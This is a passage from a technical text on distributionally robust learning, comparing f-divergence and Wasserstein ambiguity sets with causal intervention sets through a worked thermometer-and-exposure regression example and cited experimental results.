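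Suppose every thermometer jams at 0. A reading of exactly 0 has probability zero in training, so no KL ball of any radius contains this shift. Under the shift, least squares has risk 1.25, while the causal predictor still has risk 1. The interventions in the earlier proof, which set all features directly, are outside every KL ball for the same reason.

In practice the limit is tighter still, because the ball is centered on a finite sample and the opponent can only reweight the examples in it. If the highest exposure among 10,000 patients is 4, no distribution in the ball includes a patient with exposure 5.

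An intervention set can include such patients, but Christiansen and colleagues show that when interventions extend the range of the features, generalization needs strong assumptions about the function that links the features to the target. For example, one might assume that the function continues in a straight line beyond the training data.

### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

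Least squares did best in the example partly because the data were Gaussian. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves that the same thing can happen in classification for any data distribution. Its first theorem concerns 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. With only two possible losses, the opponent can only move weight from correct answers to mistakes, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate. At a KL radius of 0.45, for example, ordinary error rates of 10% and 20% become worst-case rates of 47% and 64%. As long as the worst-case rate stays below 100%, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error.

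Since 0-1 loss is hard to optimize, people train with smoother substitutes such as logistic loss or cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of these substitutes, some minimizer of the worst-case risk makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. They assume a differentiable $f$, a model class that contains all measurable functions, and access to the true training distribution.

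With a finite sample and a limited model class, the two classifiers can differ. For models with a single numerical output, Hu and colleagues show that robust training then leads to a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, one that penalizes large errors more heavily. In regression, where models are usually tested on the same loss they were trained on, this can provide robustness, but it also makes the predictor very sensitive to outliers. In classification, outliers still do harm, and lowering the surrogate loss used in training may not reduce the number of mistakes.

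Their experiments fit this account. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets with a KL radius of 0.5, then measured the error rate under a worst-case change in the class proportions. Compared with ordinary training, using the KL ball reduced this error on two datasets, left it unchanged on one and raised it on five. On one of the five, a set of satellite images, it rose from 39.5% to 47.9%. Training against an opponent who could reweight only whole classes produced better classifiers than ordinary training on seven of the eight datasets.

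When a model has more parameters than training examples, the training process creates another obstacle. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, consider linear models with squared loss and linearly independent inputs. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training.) Every gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and only one such combination fits all the examples exactly. Reweighting changes only the path to that solution, so any reweighting scheme that drives the training error to zero ends with the same parameters as ordinary training. They extend the result to very wide neural networks, provided the example weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small. They also find that regularization changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen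 the fit to the training data.

### The case for f-divergence balls

These balls suit problems where the doubt is about probabilities, not mechanisms. The simplest is sampling error, where the test distribution equals the training distribution but the modeler has only $n$ examples from it. Causal knowledge would add nothing here, since no mechanism changes. Duchi and Namkoong describe a line of work in which the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so that the worst-case risk gives a confidence bound on the true risk. In the chi-square case, the penalty is a multiple of the standard deviation of the loss divided by $\sqrt n$, much like an ordinary margin of error.

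A decision-maker may also know every possible state of the world and be unsure only of how likely each one is. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) treats such a problem with an f-divergence ball around a benchmark prior. The support limit does no harm if the list of states is complete.

Duchi and Namkoong keep the radius fixed as $n$ grows because they want protection against real shifts, especially towards unidentified subpopulations. Their argument is simplest for conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. CVaR equals the worst-case risk over all distributions that reweight the data distribution by at most $1/\alpha$ at any point, which form a limiting case of an f-divergence ball. A model with low CVaR therefore has low risk on every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. The modeler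 doesn't need group labels or a causal graph, or even to know that the groups exist.

The thermometer example shows when this works. Suppose 10% of the thermometers in the training data already have added noise of variance 10, and nobody recorded which. Least squares on all the data gives (0.67, 0.33). Duchi and Namkoong prove that, for mixtures of Gaussian groups like these, the CVaR minimizer approaches the predictor with the smallest worst-group risk as $\alpha$ goes to zero. Here that predictor is (0.92, 0.08), which a modeler who knew the graph would also choose for a shift of strength 10.

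The procedure works because the faulty thermometers produce the largest errors. If 10% of the patients instead had a virus strain that adds noise of variance 10 to severity, it would approach (0.08, 0.92) and rely almost entirely on the thermometer. In both cases it adapts to the hidden group with the largest losses, which is right if the future population may consist mostly of that group. In the original example all the thermometers are equally good, so the training data contain no group with worse thermometers to learn from.

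This protection requires more data. For divergences whose $f$ grows like $t^k$, Duchi and Namkoong show that, up to logarithmic factors, the excess worst-case risk shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ when $k=2$ but only as $n^{-1/3}$ when $k=1.5$, where the ball is larger. They also simulated rotating the labeling rule away from the one used in training. Ordinary training had the lowest average loss without a shift, and the most robust method had the lowest under large rotations. However, the loss was hinge loss, which also falls when a classifier makes the same mistakes less confidently.

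Recent theory supports these methods more than recent experiments do. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives error bounds for the test environment itself, whereas earlier bounds covered either no shift or the worst case. The part of the bound that comes from the shift is more favorable for DRO than for ordinary training. But *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) cites evidence that chi-square, KL and Wasserstein methods help little under real shifts in tabular data.

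Subpopulation shifts, where the argument for the balls is strongest, give mixed results too. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods that receive no group labels on five tabular datasets:

| Training method | Mean score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (neural network) | 72.1 | 44.7 |
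| Chi-square ball | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| CVaR | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| KL ball | 69.0 | 43.2 |

Compared with ordinary training, the chi-square ball raises the worst-group score by about three points and lowers the average score by about two. The KL ball lowers both scores overall, but its effect varies widely between datasets. It raises the worst-group score by almost 10 points on a dataset of online shoppers and lowers it by 9 on one of loan defaults.

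## Checking when a Wasserstein ball and a set of interventions give the same predictor

Unlike an f-divergence ball, a Wasserstein ball can treat a faulty thermometer differently from an unusually severe infection, because its transport cost can differ between variables. In the two-feature example, suppose the cost lets the thermometer readings move but not the exposure or the severity. The ball then gives the same predictors as interventions on the thermometer, and it gives the causal predictor once the budget reaches 1. If both features can move at the same transport cost, the ball gives quite different predictors, which rely more on the thermometer than on the exposure.

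### The worst case over a Wasserstein ball

A transport plan from $P$ to $Q$ specifies where the probability at each data point goes. Formally, it is a joint distribution $\pi$ of two data points, $U$ with distribution $P$ and $W$ with distribution $Q$. If moving one unit of probability from $u$ to $w$ costs $c(u,w)$, the optimal transport cost is that of the cheapest plan:

$$D_c(P,Q)=\inf_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[c(U,W)].$$

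The ball with budget $\delta$ contains every $Q$ with $D_c(P,Q)\le\delta$.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference And Applications to Machine Learning*, use a cost for regression under which only the features can move. Moving a point from $(x,y)$ to $(x',y')$ costs $\|x-x'\|^2$ if $y=y'$ and is infinitely expensive otherwise. For a linear predictor $b$ and squared loss, they prove that the worst-case risk is

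$$\Big(\sqrt{R_P(b)}+\sqrt\delta\,\|b\|\Big)^2.$$

A short argument gives the same formula:

1. Let $r=Y-b^\top X$ be the error at a data point. If the opponent moves the features by $\Delta$, the error becomes $r-b^\top\Delta$.
2. Root-mean-square size obeys the triangle inequality, so the new root-mean-square error is at most $\sqrt{R_P(b)}$ plus the root-mean-square size of $b^\top\Delta$.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|b^\top\Delta|\le\|b\|\,\|\Delta\|$, and the budget limits the root-mean-square length of $\Delta$ to $\sqrt\delta$. This gives the formula as an upper bound.
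4. The opponent reaches the bound by moving each point against the direction of $b$, by a distance proportional to $r$. Every error then grows by the same factor.

The original proof uses a dual problem, which also works for other losses:

$$\sup_{D_c(P,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\delta+\mathbb E_P\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(x',Y)-\gamma\|x'-X\|^2\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

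Here $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of transport, and each point moves to wherever the loss minus the penalty for the move is largest. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, state this duality for any reference distribution, so we can center the ball on the exact distribution of the two-feature example instead of a sample.

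The penalty depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the largest change in any single feature, $\|b\|$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the method is the square-root lasso, a standard tool for selecting variables.

A predictor with $b=0$ ignores the features, so moving them cannot increase its error. Larger budgets therefore shrink the coefficients towards zero. The 2021 tutorial shows this in 1,000 simulated datasets of 100 points each. With two features whose correlation was 0.95 or −0.95, the robust estimates varied much less from dataset to dataset than the least squares estimates, but they were biased towards zero. That bias can be worth accepting when the concern is sampling error, but protecting against interventions requires shrinking the coefficients towards a different point.

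### The worst case over additive interventions

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study environments of the form

$$X=A+\eta,\qquad Y=b^{*\top}X+\xi.$$

The vector $b^*$ contains the causal coefficients. The noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ may be correlated, but they have mean zero and the same joint distribution in every environment. Only the shift $A$ changes between environments, and it is independent of the noise. The ambiguity set contains every environment in which the second-moment matrix $\mathbb E[AA^\top]$ is at most $M$, meaning that $\mathbb E[(v^\top A)^2]\le v^\top Mv$ for every vector $v$.

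Substituting the equations, the error of $b$ is $(b^*-b)^\top A+(b^*-b)^\top\eta+\xi$. The shift is independent of the other two terms, which have mean zero, so the cross terms vanish. If $P$ is the environment without a shift, the worst-case risk is

$$R_P(b)+(b^*-b)^\top M\,(b^*-b).$$

The extra term is zero at $b=b^*$, so stronger shifts pull the coefficients towards $b^*$, at least in the directions that $M$ covers. Kostin and colleagues also give the minimizer in closed form,

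$$b=b^*+(M+\Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi},$$

where $\Sigma_\eta$ is the covariance matrix of $\eta$ and $\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$ its covariance with $\xi$. The second term is the part of the prediction that exploits the correlation between the features and the noise in $Y$. It shrinks as $M$ grows.

The shift $A$ is what arrives at the features after an intervention has passed through the causal graph. In the two-feature example, noise $n_1$ added to the exposure also raises the severity, and through it the thermometer reading, by the same amount. If the thermometer gets its own noise $n_2$, the total shift is $A=(n_1,\,n_1+n_2)$. With variances $m_1$ and $m_2$ and $b^*=(1,0)$, the extra term is

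$$m_1(1-b_1-b_2)^2+m_2b_2^2.$$

The part with $m_1$ vanishes for any predictor whose coefficients sum to 1, which is why noise in the exposure harmed neither least squares nor the causal predictor earlier.

### When only the thermometer can move

Suppose all the shifts are applied to a group $S$ of features whose causal coefficients are zero, and do not propagate to features outside the group. Then $b^*-b$ equals $-b_S$ on the group. If $M$ allows second moments up to $m$ in every direction within the group, the worst-case risk over interventions is $R_P(b)+m\|b_S\|^2$. If the transport cost allows movement only within the group, the worst-case risk over the ball is $(\sqrt{R_P(b)}+\sqrt\delta\,\|b_S\|)^2$.

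Both expressions depend on $b$ only through the training risk and $\|b_S\|$, and both increase with each. So whichever one we minimize, the solution has the lowest training risk among all predictors with the same or smaller $\|b_S\|$. Those predictors form a single path, from least squares to the best predictor that ignores the group. Because $\sqrt{R_P(b)}$ and $R_P(b)$ are both convex in $b$, each method reaches every point on the path, except that the interventions reach the far end only in the limit. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives the exchange rate between the radii:

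$$\delta=\frac{m^2\|b_S\|^2}{R_P(b)},$$

evaluated at the shared solution. The match requires the cost and $M$ to agree on the relative treatment of the features. If one feature costs twice as much to move as another, it must have half the maximum noise variance.

In the example, a shift strength of 2 gives the coefficients (0.75, 0.25). Their training risk is $0.75^2+0.25^2=0.625$, so the matching budget is $4\times0.0625/0.625=0.4$. Other strengths work the same way:

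| Shift strength $m$ | Matching budget $\delta$ | Coefficients | Worst-case risk over interventions | Worst-case risk over the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.82 | (0.92, 0.08) | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Unlimited | 1 or more | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The worst-case risks differ because the ball allows the thermometer errors to depend on the patient. At a budget of 0.4, the opponent lowers each reading by 0.8 times the amount by which the predictor underestimates that patient's severity. This makes every error 1.2 times as large, which independent noise cannot do, and raises the risk from 0.625 to 0.9. The causal structure still allows this shift, because the shift changes only how the readings arise and leaves the joint distribution of exposure and severity unchanged. This ball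 is therefore also an intervention set, for a wider class of changes to the thermometer.

The same freedom explains why a finite budget is enough to produce the causal predictor. The reading is $X_2=X_1+e_Y+e_2$. Subtracting $e_Y$ from every reading is a mean squared change of $\mathbb E[e_Y^2]=1$ and leaves $X_1+e_2$, which adds no information about severity once the exposure is known. A ball with a budget of at least 1 contains this distribution, where no predictor has lower risk than (1, 0). Since (1, 0) has risk 1 throughout the ball, it is the minimax solution. Independent noise only reduces the information in the thermometer reading, so it must be unlimited to produce the causal predictor.

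Neither set contains the other, even when they give the same predictor. If the noise is Gaussian, the way to turn a noise variance of 1 into 3 with the smallest budget is to stretch each reading's deviation from the true severity by a factor of $\sqrt3$. This requires a budget of $(\sqrt3-1)^2\approx0.54$, so the ball with budget 0.4 does not contain the shift of strength 2. A modeler who raises the budget to 0.54 to include that shift gets the predictor (0.80, 0.20) instead, whose risk under the shift is 0.76, slightly above the optimal 0.75.

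With one further restriction, the radii and the worst-case risks also match. In *Tikhonov Regularization is Optimal Transport Robust under Martingale Constraints*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) require the opponent's moves to average zero at each original data point. The opponent can then spread the readings out but can no longer push a given patient's reading in a chosen direction. In the expansion of $(r-b^\top\Delta)^2$, the cross term $-2r\,b^\top\Delta$ averages to zero, and the worst-case risk becomes the training risk plus $\delta\|b\|^2$. If only the thermometer reading can move, this is $R_P(b)+\delta b_2^2$, the formula for additive noise with $m=\delta$. The opponent attains the maximum with normally distributed noise independent of the data.

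This match is useful in practice because the penalty on $b_2$ does not involve the unknown value of $b^*$. The modeler needs only one training environment and the knowledge that the thermometer can shift and does not cause the severity. The modeler encodes that knowledge in the transport cost, which can also come from data or a causal graph.

### When the exposure can move too

Now let both features move at the same price, with $Y$ still fixed. The penalty covers both coefficients, so the ball follows the path of ridge regression, which minimizes $R_P(b)+m\|b\|^2$. At $m=2$, setting the derivatives to zero gives

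$$3b_1+b_2=1,\qquad b_1+5b_2=2,$$

so the coefficients are $(3/14,\,5/14)$, or about (0.21, 0.36). Without the averaging restriction, a budget of about 0.96 gives the same coefficients. This predictor gives the spurious feature more weight than the cause. If the thermometers do get noise of variance 2, its risk is 0.98, hardly better than the 1.0 of least squares and well above the 0.75 of (0.75, 0.25).

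The Wasserstein ball misrepresents interventions on the exposure. Intervening on the exposure also changes the severity and the thermometer reading, but the ball shifts the recorded exposure without changing the severity, as if exposure had no effect on the infection. It therefore penalizes $b_1^2$, whereas the intervention formula penalizes $(1-b_1-b_2)^2$. If real interventions add noise of variance 2 to both features, the intervention formula still gives $(b_1, b_2) = (0.75, 0.25)$, the same as when they add noise only to the thermometer reading.

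Larger budgets make the ball's predictor worse, and none of them gives the causal predictor. The covariance with severity is 2 for the thermometer and 1 for the exposure, so as the coefficients shrink, the ratio of the thermometer's coefficient to the exposure's approaches 2 to 1. At budgets of 2.5 or more, both coefficients are exactly zero, and the predictor makes the same guess for every patient.

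Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Anchor regression* that independent measurement error in the features adds $\sum_k\mathbb E[\xi_k^2]\,b_k^2$ to the risk, where $\xi_k$ is the error in feature $k$. If a shift can add an error of variance up to $\gamma$ to every feature, the minimax solution is ridge regression with penalty $\gamma$. Such errors can arise, for example, when patients misremember their contacts, which changes the recorded exposure but not how ill they are.

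This is consistent with the causal formula if we treat the recorded exposure as a separate variable. The true exposure causes the recorded exposure, which does not cause the severity. When the model's only inputs are records, every causal coefficient is zero, so pulling the coefficients towards $b^*$ moves them towards zero.

The table compares four predictors. The added noise has variance 2 in each affected feature. "Intervention on the exposure" means that the severity and the reading respond to it.

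| Predictor | No shift | Noise in the thermometer | Intervention on the exposure | Errors in both records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Ridge (0.21, 0.36) | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Thermometer shifts only (0.75, 0.25) | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.88 |
| Causal (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The causal predictor does worst when the records are unreliable, because it puts all its weight on one of them. Whoever chooses a transport cost must therefore decide, for each feature, whether a change in its value would be a real change that $Y$ responds to or only a change in the record.

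### A Wasserstein ball around instrumental-variable regression

A ball can also give causal coefficients if its center is a distribution with the confounding removed. Economists remove confounding with instrumental variables. An instrument $Z$ affects the feature $X$, is unrelated to the hidden causes that $X$ and $Y$ share, and influences $Y$ only through $X$. In studies of how years of schooling affect wages, a classic instrument is whether someone grew up near a college. Two-stage least squares first predicts $X$ from $Z$ and then regresses $Y$ on that prediction. The prediction varies only with the instrument, so the hidden causes no longer bias the result.

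Qu and Kwon (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Instrumental Variables Estimation*, predict both $X$ and $Y$ from the instruments and put a Wasserstein ball around the predicted values, $\hat X$ and $\hat Y$. In this ball $Y$ can move as well, at the same price as the features, which adds a 1 to the penalty. The resulting estimator, called DRIVE, minimizes

$$\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_i(\hat Y_i-b^\top\hat X_i)^2}+\sqrt{\delta\,(\|b\|^2+1)}.$$

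Qu and Kwon prove that, with valid instruments, the estimate converges to the true causal effect as the sample grows, even though the second term pulls the coefficients towards zero. The budget can stay fixed at a positive value, as long as it is below a limit that depends on the strength of the instruments.

A case with one feature shows why. If the true effect is 1 and the instrument and its effect on $X$ have unit scale, the large-sample objective is

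$$|b-1|+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{b^2+1}.$$

The first term has a kink at $b=1$, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. The second term has slope $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ there, which exceeds 1 only when $\delta$ exceeds 2, so the minimum stays at $b=1$ until then. At $\delta=5$ the minimum is at 0.5. The kink exists because the instruments have removed all the noise, which makes the risk zero at the true effect. In the two-feature example the training risk never falls below 0.5, so the square root of the risk has no kink to keep the coefficients at their causal values.

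In simulations with a true effect of 1 and 2,000 data points, DRIVE and two-stage least squares both had a mean squared error of 0.03 when the instruments were valid. In the most severe violation, where the instruments affected $Y$ directly and also correlated with the hidden cause, the error was 0.82 for two-stage least squares, 0.37 for ordinary least squares and 0.14 for DRIVE. These results may overstate DRIVE's advantage, because all the reported violations are positive. If the instruments also raise $X$, positive violations push the estimate above 1, so shrinking it towards zero helps. Negative violations would push the estimate below 1, and shrinkage would then add to the error.

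They also tested prediction under a real shift, using data on schooling and wages from nine regions of the United States. They trained on some regions and tested on others with different average levels of education. DRIVE had a lower error than ordinary least squares in seven of the nine splits, tied in one and did worse in one. When they trained on the three least educated regions and tested on the three most educated, the errors were 0.364 for DRIVE, 0.444 for ordinary least squares and 0.537 for two-stage least squares. Two-stage least squares aims to estimate the causal effect and did worst, so the causal coefficients alone do not explain DRIVE's gain, and shrinkage probably accounts for much of it.

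### Beyond linear predictors and squared loss

The formula for the ball has counterparts for several other losses, all for linear predictors. For logistic regression and support vector machines, Blanchet and colleagues (2016) show that the worst-case risk is exactly the training loss plus $\delta\|b\|$ if the ball is defined using the distance moved instead of its square. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) gives similar identities for quantile loss and for Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors.

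For smooth losses and nonlinear models, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) shows that, for small budgets, the worst-case risk is approximately the training risk plus $\sqrt\delta$ times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss with respect to the data. For a linear predictor with squared loss, the root-mean-square gradient is $2\sqrt{R_P(b)}\,\|b\|$, and multiplying it by $\sqrt\delta$ gives the middle term in the expansion of the exact formula.

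The first-order effects of independent noise cancel because the noise is as likely to push a reading up as down. For small noise of variance $m$, the added risk is therefore about $m/2$ times the average curvature of the loss in the shifted feature. The intervention set thus penalizes curvature, whereas the ball penalizes slope. For a linear predictor with squared loss, the curvature is $2b_2^2$, so both penalties reduce to functions of the training risk and $|b_2|$, which is why the two methods followed the same path. For a nonlinear predictor, the slope and the curvature can vary separately, and the two methods can give different predictors at every radius.

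The averaging restriction of Li and colleagues does not restore the match between the Wasserstein ball and the set of interventions. For losses other than squared error, they obtain only upper and lower bounds on the worst-case risk. In logistic regression, for example, this risk is at most the training loss plus $\delta\|b\|^2/8$.

The equivalence still holds at the endpoint of the path, however. Suppose again that only the thermometer reading can move, and that the budget is large enough to make it independent of the severity given the exposure. A finite budget is enough if the reading has finite variance. The best function of the exposure is then the minimax solution for any loss and any class of predictors that contains this function, by the argument of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. So a modeler who wants full protection against changes in certain features can use a large enough ball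 or simply leave those features out, while linearity and squared loss matter for partial protection.

The closed form for interventions has the same limits. With squared loss and a linear model, only the second moments of the shift matter, but other losses depend on its whole distribution. Sola and colleagues learn a representation of the features first, which gives what they believe is the first guarantee for limited shifts in a nonlinear causal model. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies a causal penalty to boosted decision trees and justifies this by intuition from the linear case. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) notes that extending DRIVE to nonlinear models is also an open problem.

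## Setting transport costs that say which features may shift

The equal-cost ball failed in the two-feature example because it moved the recorded exposure without moving the severity. A modeler can correct this by changing the transport cost. The simplest way is to set a weight for each feature by hand, which is enough in this example. If nobody knows the right weights, the modeler can try to learn them algorithmically from several environments. If a causal model is available, the modeler can measure distance on its noise variables, so that moving a cause also moves its effects.

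### Weights set by hand

Give each feature $k$ a weight $w_k$ and let a move cost $\sum_k w_k(x_k-x_k')^2$, with an infinite price for changing $Y$. The earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument still works, and the penalty $\|b\|$ in the worst-case risk becomes

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k b_k^2/w_k}.$$

A heavier weight makes a feature harder to move and so reduces the penalty on its coefficient. An infinite weight removes the penalty.

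In the table, the thermometer has weight 1 and the weight on the exposure varies. Each row shows the predictor that minimizes the training risk plus twice the squared penalty. Minimizing the worst-case risk over a ball with a matching budget gives the same predictor.

| Weight on the exposure | Coefficients | Risk if the thermometers get noise of variance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.21, 0.36) | 0.98 |
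| 4 | (0.46, 0.31) | 0.82 |
| 10 | (0.60, 0.28) | 0.77 |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.25) | 0.75 |
| Infinite | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 |

At this strength, a weight of 10 is almost as good as an infinite one. At larger budgets it is worse, because with any finite weight $w_1$ both coefficients shrink to zero once the budget reaches $(w_1+4)/2$, which is 7 for a weight of 10 and 52 for a weight of 100. Only an infinite weight leads to the causal predictor and keeps the solution there as the budget grows.

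Putting the infinite weight on the wrong feature is worse than using no ball at all. If the modeler holds the thermometer fixed and lets the exposure shift, the same calculation gives (0.13, 0.63). This solution has a risk of 1.38 under the noisier thermometers, compared with 1.0 for least squares.

Leaving a feature off the list of movable ones can also increase the risk if that feature shifts. Suppose two thermometers have independent errors of variance 1, and the modeler allows only one of them to shift. Least squares gives the exposure and each thermometer a coefficient of 1/3. With a large budget, the robust fit drops the listed thermometer and raises the other thermometer's coefficient to 1/2. If the unlisted thermometer then gets additional noise of variance 2, the robust fit has a risk of 1.0, compared with 0.56 for least squares.

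The weights can also depend on the data point. Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang (2018), in *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a transport cost $(x-x')^\top A(x)(x-x')$, where the matrix $A(x)$ sets the weights at $x$. In their stock portfolio example, option prices imply how much traders expect each stock to fluctuate, so the modeler can lower the transport cost of changing returns when the expected fluctuations are larger. This uses information about the future that past returns may not contain.

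### Weights learned from environments

An early attempt to learn the weights came from Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*. Their cost is

$$c_w\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\sum_k w_k^2(x_k-x_k')^2\quad\text{if } y=y',$$

and infinite otherwise. Every $w_k$ is at least 1, and the smallest equals 1. They look for weights that minimize

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}L^e(\theta(w))+\alpha\max_{p,q\in\mathcal E}\big(L^p(\theta(w))-L^q(\theta(w))\big).$$

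Here $\mathcal E$ is the set of training environments, $L^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $\theta(w)$ are the model parameters that robust training produces with weights $w$. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the importance of equal losses across environments. Ideally, stable features end up with very large weights and unstable ones with weights near 1.

The algorithm alternates between the model and the weights:

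1. With $w$ fixed, move each training example by gradient ascent on its loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost. (Liu and colleagues fix the penalty $\lambda$ instead of a budget, which is cheaper to compute.)
2. Update $\theta$ by gradient descent on the moved examples.
3. Estimate how the weights affect the moved examples, how those affect $\theta$, and how $\theta$ affects the objective. Multiply the three derivatives, take a gradient step on $w$, and project the result back onto the allowed weights.

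In one of their simulations, which resembles the two-feature example, stable features cause the target, and the target causes unstable features with noise that varies. They trained on three environments and tested on seven others, where the unstable features were less informative. The table gives prediction errors in the first training environment and the last test environment. Invariant risk minimization, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, penalizes a model if rescaling its output would lower the loss in some environment.

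| Method | 5 stable, 5 unstable: training | 5 stable, 5 unstable: test | 9 stable, 1 unstable: training | 9 stable, 1 unstable: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.281 | 0.824 | 0.272 | 0.580 |
| Equal-cost Wasserstein ball | 0.282 | 1.165 | 0.300 | 0.596 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 0.287 | 0.504 | 0.306 | 0.394 |
| Stable Adversarial Learning | 0.324 | 0.458 | 0.290 | 0.294 |

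Training with the equal-cost ball did worse than ordinary training in both test environments. This may be because equal costs can make a predictor rely less on causes and more on effects, as in the two-feature example.

The results on real data were weaker. Liu and colleagues trained their method to predict house prices near Seattle using houses built between 1900 and 1919, and tested it on newer ones as well. It had the lowest average error, but it did worse than two competitors on houses from the training decades. On images of digits whose color misleadingly predicts the label, it reached 57% accuracy. Guessing gives 50%, and a classifier that used only the digit's shape could have reached 80%, since they flipped 20% of the labels at random.

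They also prove that the learned set is smaller than an equal-cost ball with the same budget. This holds whenever all the weights are at least 1, regardless of which features get the large ones, so it is not evidence that the algorithm finds the right features. Their theory also assumes that the unstable features add nothing to the prediction once the stable ones are known. That assumption is false in the simulation above and in the two-feature example, where the thermometer improves the prediction even when the exposure is known.

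The learned transport costs depend on how the training environments differ. If they differ in thermometer noise, the gap between their losses is proportional to $b_2^2$, and the objective favors a low transport cost for the thermometer. If they differ in the noise in severity, the gap is proportional to $(1-b_2)^2$, and the objective favors a high cost for the thermometer and a low one for the exposure. That is the wrong choice if the thermometers change later.

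Xu, Wood and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PCA with Data-Adaptive Wasserstein Geometry*, replace the separate weights with a matrix, so that the transport cost can depend on direction. They apply this to principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that reconstruct the data with the least error. They prove that with equal costs, a ball of any radius gives the same directions as the ordinary method. Unequal costs change the answer, and they compare two ways of deriving such costs from the training data. One assigns low costs to moves in coordinates where the ordinary components leave much of the variation unexplained, and the other to moves in coordinates where the leading components capture a lot of variation.

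In their simulations, variance along certain directions grew at test time. When the leading training components mostly missed those directions, the first cost reduced the error by 9.6% and the second by 2.9%. When the components captured much more of them, the first cost increased the error by 0.7% and the second reduced it by 11.8%. With no shift, either cost could increase the error by up to 2.7%. So adapting the cost to the training data still requires assuming where future variation will occur. Xu and colleagues also report reductions of 12% to 30% on real image features, though they picked transfers where they expected the ordinary components to miss relevant variation.

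Another approach tunes the matrix to the decision. In *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning*, Wu, Ning and Shi (2025) adjust the matrix to lower a controller's operating cost over a range of starting conditions. They also adjust the radius so that the ball still contains the true distribution with high probability. This tuning makes the controller less cautious about sampling error, but it doesn't identify which variables may shift later. Without shifted data, nothing in the two-feature example would make the tuning penalize the thermometer.

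### Distances measured on noise variables

Separate weights can't express how a change in one variable carries over to others. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) therefore measures distance on the noise variables of a causal model. When the noise is additive and the equations are known, each data point corresponds to one set of noise values. The cost of moving between two points is the distance between their noise values.

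In one of their examples, each unit of education raises income by 2 units. Adding 0.05 to the noise in education therefore raises education by 0.05 and income by 0.10. An ordinary distance that adds up these changes gives 0.15, while the noise distance is 0.05 because only one mechanism has changed.

Their purpose is fairness. They want similar people to get similar predictions, so they let protected attributes such as gender change for free, and they keep $Y$ fixed. For linear models without protected attributes, their result replaces the penalty $\|b\|$ with $\|M^\top b\|$, where $M$ is the matrix that turns noise into features. Their causal model covers only the features, so the two-feature example, where $Y$ causes one of the features, needs an extension:

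1. Let the opponent change $e_1$ by $\Delta_1$ and $e_2$ by $\Delta_2$ at a cost of $\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2$. Put an infinite price on changing $e_Y$, the noise in severity.
2. Follow the changes through the equations. The exposure and the severity both rise by $\Delta_1$, and the thermometer reading rises by $\Delta_1+\Delta_2$.
3. The prediction error therefore changes by $(1-b_1-b_2)\Delta_1-b_2\Delta_2$.
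4. By the same argument as before, the worst-case risk is
$$\Big(\sqrt{R_P(b)}+\sqrt\delta\,\big\|(1-b_1-b_2,\;b_2)\big\|\Big)^2.$$

The penalty is zero only at (1, 0), the causal predictor. Its square has the same form as the extra term for additive interventions, $m_1(1-b_1-b_2)^2+m_2b_2^2$, when $m_1=m_2$. Setting $b_1=1-b_2$ makes the first entry of the penalty zero and also lowers the training risk, so the ball gives the same predictors as a ball in which only the thermometer can move.

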